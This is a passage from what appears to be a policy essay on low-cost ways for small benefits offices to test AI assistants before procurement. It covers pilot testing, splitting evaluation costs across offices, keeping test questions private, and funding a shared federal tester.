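
For small purchases, OCP recommends "essential due diligence", which means security and compliance documents, service levels and clear costs. This is realistic, but it includes no test of behaviour, and a cheap assistant can mislead as many people as an expensive one. The International Network does not say which steps evaluators with few resources should take first, but they could follow Kane's advice to concentrate on the most doubtful assumptions. A small office could begin with 100 questions about individual circumstances and 60 conversations involving false beliefs, which would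 take about 56 hours. If the assistant fails, the office can skip the rest of the evaluation. If it passes, the office still knows little about how claimants will use it, and should start with a pilot.

Offices with similar needs can also share the work. If 20 of them split the $51,000, each pays about $2,600. Each would still need perhaps 100 questions on its own rules, at about $2,100, which brings its total to about $4,700, or nearly a quarter of a $20,000 contract, before any monitoring. Sharing works best for writing questions and grading replies. Offices can share the pilot's results only if they use the same version with the same prompts and have similar claimants, and each has to choose its own pass mark. A wrong answer key would give all 20 offices misleading scores, and a leak becomes more likely as more people handle the questions.

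Some of the institutions needed already exist. NIST has agreed with GSA to support evaluation during federal procurement for USAi, GSA's platform for trying AI models. NIST's closed testing programme, which so far covers images, shows how a central laboratory could keep questions private. Ghosh, ariG23498 and colleagues (2026), in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, argue for openly shared tasks and tools, which would leave each evaluator more time to apply expertise in its own field and to work on validation. A benefits consortium could publish its testing software and grading rules but keep the questions private.

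A shared tester needs steady funding. GSA's Office of Evaluation Sciences completed more than 120 evaluations for federal agencies starting in 2015, partly with experts on temporary assignment. Ho and colleagues consider it a model for shared evaluation, but report that it no longer exists. Offices that rely on a shared tester should keep copies of the questions and grades, and agree in advance who will run the monthly checks if the tester closes.
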